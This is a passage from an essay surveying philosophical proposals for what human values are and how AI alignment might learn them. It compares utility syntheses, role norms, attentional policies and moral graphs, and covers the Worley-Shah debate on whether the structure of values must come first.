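An observer can't tell from his first Saturday which explanation is right, so using the formula requires other evidence about why he went. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, such as a smoker's belief that smoking hardly affects his health. The structure adds reasons to a utility function but still outputs one number per outcome, so it doesn't help with the student who couldn't rank law and music, for whom we needed a set of utility functions.

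### Reasons and roles in place of preferences

In de Font-Reaulx's formula, people value something only for its own sake or for its effect on further outcomes. But people often give other kinds of reasons, such as "because I promised".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people arrive at preferences by considering such reasons. In doing so, people apply evaluative concepts, judging one act disloyal or another generous. The resulting preference doesn't include these judgements. For example, two men can have identical preferences when one keeps a promise out of loyalty and the other out of fear of gossip, but they would want different advice if they could break the promise in secret.

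They suggest that machines learn these concepts and how people weigh different values against each other or decline to do so. They consider learning a reward function appropriate only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

They also want a general assistant to meet the standards of its role instead of matching preferences, which vary too much with time and context to guide it. The people affected would negotiate these standards. The input is a role and a situation, and the output is what the role requires or permits. The evidence is people's judgements about particular norms, which can differ from what people prefer overall. For example, the man may think he is obliged to go and also wish he weren't.

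An assistant that follows such norms would probably tell him to talk to his friend. He made the promise to her, so she can release him from it. The assistant would also refuse to send her a false excuse, even if he preferred that.

But this describes a good assistant better than it describes the man's values. If his friend releases him, the assistant still needs to know whether he would rather hear the concert or spend the day with her. People also disagree about what a good assistant does, and they may not reach an agreement by negotiating.

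### Values as what a person pays attention to

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also argues that preferences leave out too much. A record of what someone chose mixes their values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Values written as plain text, such as an AI company's instruction to a model to be helpful, leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could interpret "be helpful" as a reason to supply them, to refuse, or to explain the material without answering.

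Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have. Under such a model, for example, only things that are part of living well might count as values, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. A change of values might count as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one.

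Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues that treats values as attentional policies, which specify what a person attends to when making a choice in a given situation. A language model interviews people to find out what they attend to. One question was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people at first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they attended to things like whether she could talk to mentors she trusted.

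People then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. These judgements link the values in a "moral graph". *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* explains that an algorithm such as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, can then identify which values apply in which situations. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of Americans, and 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

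That is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but not that values are attentional policies, because people can find a procedure fair whatever kind of thing values are.

In the promise example, the assistant would ask the man what he was paying attention to when he turned down the ticket. Movers are an excellent substitute if he was thinking about whether the furniture would arrive safely, but no substitute if he was thinking about whether his friend would have company on a hard day. If his answer is accurate, it supplies the information missing from de Font-Reaulx's calculation.

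The most serious difficulty is that knowing what to attend to doesn't settle what to do. The man may attend both to his friend's company and to his own need for a rest, and the policy doesn't rank them. Even with a finished moral graph, someone has to use the winning values to choose a response, and the method doesn't include that step. Edelman and colleagues also warn that when people talk to a language model for long enough, it becomes hard to distinguish what they would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted, a warning that applies to these interviews too. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

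### Several types at once

Each proposal may be right about some values. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that alignment researchers shouldn't treat all values as uniform elements of one master utility function, and he gives religious values as an example of a distinct type. A taste for concerts comes in degrees, and most people would give up a concert for enough money. But a believer may regard a vow to God as binding however much money they are offered, so the vow works more like a rule.

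Smart and colleagues would add that what a value means depends on the society in which people hold it, so a list of types drawn up in one culture may not fit another. They think alignment researchers have neglected anthropologists' detailed work on this.

Miller's claim fits ordinary experience, but it makes conflicts harder to resolve. The man can't both keep his promise and go to the concert on Saturday, so if the promise is a rule and the concert is a taste, he needs a way to choose between them. Putting both on a common scale would turn them back into a single type, and giving rules strict priority would make him miss the concert for even the most trivial promise.

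The proposals would lead the assistant to do quite different things about the movers:

| What values are | What goes in | What comes out | Advice about the movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synthesised utility function | Conflicting comparisons and the mental models behind them | A number for each history of the world | Depends on whether sending movers counts as keeping his word |
| Inputs to decisions | Valence | An action | None until neuroscientists know more |
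| Concepts that carry feelings | A concept and a context | A good or bad feeling | Hire them if he would feel fine about it |
| A structure of basic and derived values | An outcome and the person's beliefs | A number | Hire them if he cared about the move, but not if he cared about his word |
| Reasons and norms for roles | A role and a situation | What the role requires or permits | Ask the friend first |
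| Attentional policies | A situation that calls for a choice | Things to attend to | Ask him what mattered last time |

The proposals differ most when his feelings don't match his reasons. If he would forget his friend as soon as the music started, Sotala's proposal favours the movers, while an assistant that followed the norms of promising would still have him ask her.

### Whether the type has to come first

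Worley thinks building aligned AI probably requires a mathematically precise understanding of the structure of human values, though not of their content. He argues that we couldn't rely on an AI to discover the structure, because we would have to understand values well enough ourselves to check its answer.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but denied that they have to resolve the confusion first. He said that he and his friends are all confused about values, yet his friends are more or less aligned with him. He thought AI systems that were like his friends but superintelligent would be broadly fine.

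Worley's answer relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. Friends can be slightly wrong about what we want without doing much harm because they aren't powerful enough for it to matter much. A superintelligence would push the same small error much further. Worley compares such a superintelligence to rulers who he thinks meant well but did great harm, citing Stalin's collectivisation of farms as one example.

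Shah thought Worley was asserting this danger without arguing for it. He said he judges his friends not only by their behaviour but also by what he knows about how people work. He would want comparable knowledge of an AI, such as what its training rewards and how it answers hypothetical questions early on, while people can still understand it. Studying whatever generates values may also be harder than studying values, since it is easier to model humans than to model evolution.

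Steiner disagreed with Worley for a different reason, saying that the aim is a trustworthy process for learning values, so nobody needs to verify the final answer. He thought we can't write down the correct structure of values any more than their correct content, because "values" is a vague human concept in both respects. Worley partly conceded, accepting that some unknown amount of understanding short of a full solution might be enough, and called his own position conservative.

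Some developers have in effect sided with Shah. In a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, OpenAI researchers assumed that they could align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first answering the philosophical questions about human values.

Worley's argument is strongest if a mistake about the structure of human values can't be detected. Some mistakes can be, as when someone's purchases fail Afriat's test. But a model that fits behavior well can still have the wrong structure, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their degenerate explanations.

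A trustworthy process can't be neutral about what kind of thing values are either. Edelman and colleagues point out that we could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, so we have to choose a few. To find out whether a man values integrity, we might ask about promises he has to keep under pressure. But we only know this is a good question because we already have some idea of what integrity is. Shah's friends have such ideas too, although they couldn't state them as a theory.

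Both sides seem partly right. Every method for learning values starts with an assumption about what kind of thing they are, but the assumption needn't be precise or permanent if people can notice mistakes and correct them. How precise it has to be depends on how much power the machine has before anyone can correct it. This was the underlying disagreement between Worley and Shah.

### Tests that could separate the proposals

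None of these works tests its proposal against a rival on the same people. Sotala comes closest by applying eight criteria to his own framework and to Eren Sezener's, including whether a theory can represent inner conflict and whether it can extend existing values to new situations. Sezener equates a person's values with a reward function and favours simple explanations of their actions. Sotala admits that his own framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

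Prediction in new situations is the most straightforward test. Sotala gives the example of American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above his land. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 1946. Someone who knew what people wanted from owning land could have guessed that they would give up control of the airspace, but someone who knew only that they preferred unlimited ownership would have predicted the opposite.

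Researchers could do something similar with promises by fitting several proposals to people's answers about ordinary promises, then asking about a promise nobody else knows about, made to a friend who has since died. Keeping it can't affect her, and she can't release anyone from it. De Font-Reaulx's formula predicts that people will keep the promise even when doing so is a burden only if they value keeping their word for its own sake, or if keeping it affects something else they value. Sotala's framework predicts that whether they keep it depends on how they feel when they think of her.

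A theory of values would also have to predict better than statistics alone. De Font-Reaulx grants that Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like from data about other listeners, without a theory of values. Unusual cases are therefore the best tests of a theory, because there is little data about them. Even then, the best predictor needn't be the best account of values. Armstrong's synthesis might predict poorly without being wrong, because a person won't always do what their synthesised utility function recommends.

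Another test is whether people endorse the result on reflection. The man could read the assistant's account of why he kept his promise, then say whether he recognises himself in it and wants to go on choosing that way. Because people tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves, a careful researcher would mix in accounts written about other people, see whether he picks out his own, and ask again a month later. This test would be harder to pass than one that asks whether the process was fair. It would still miss anything he is wrong about in himself, as it would with a smoker in denial.

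A proposal should also give definite guidance. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same proposal and the same evidence about the man, then checking whether the teams give the same advice about the movers. If they don't, the teams are supplying part of the answer themselves. The instruction to be helpful would probably fail this test, as the exam example suggests. A finished utility function would pass easily, but Armstrong's procedure might not, because the teams would have to agree on how to build the utility function.

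This test can favor the wrong proposals if researchers apply it only to people like the man. A proposal that always yields a best option would also yield one for the student with two job offers. If she has no ranking of law and music, every team should report that her values don't determine which is better.
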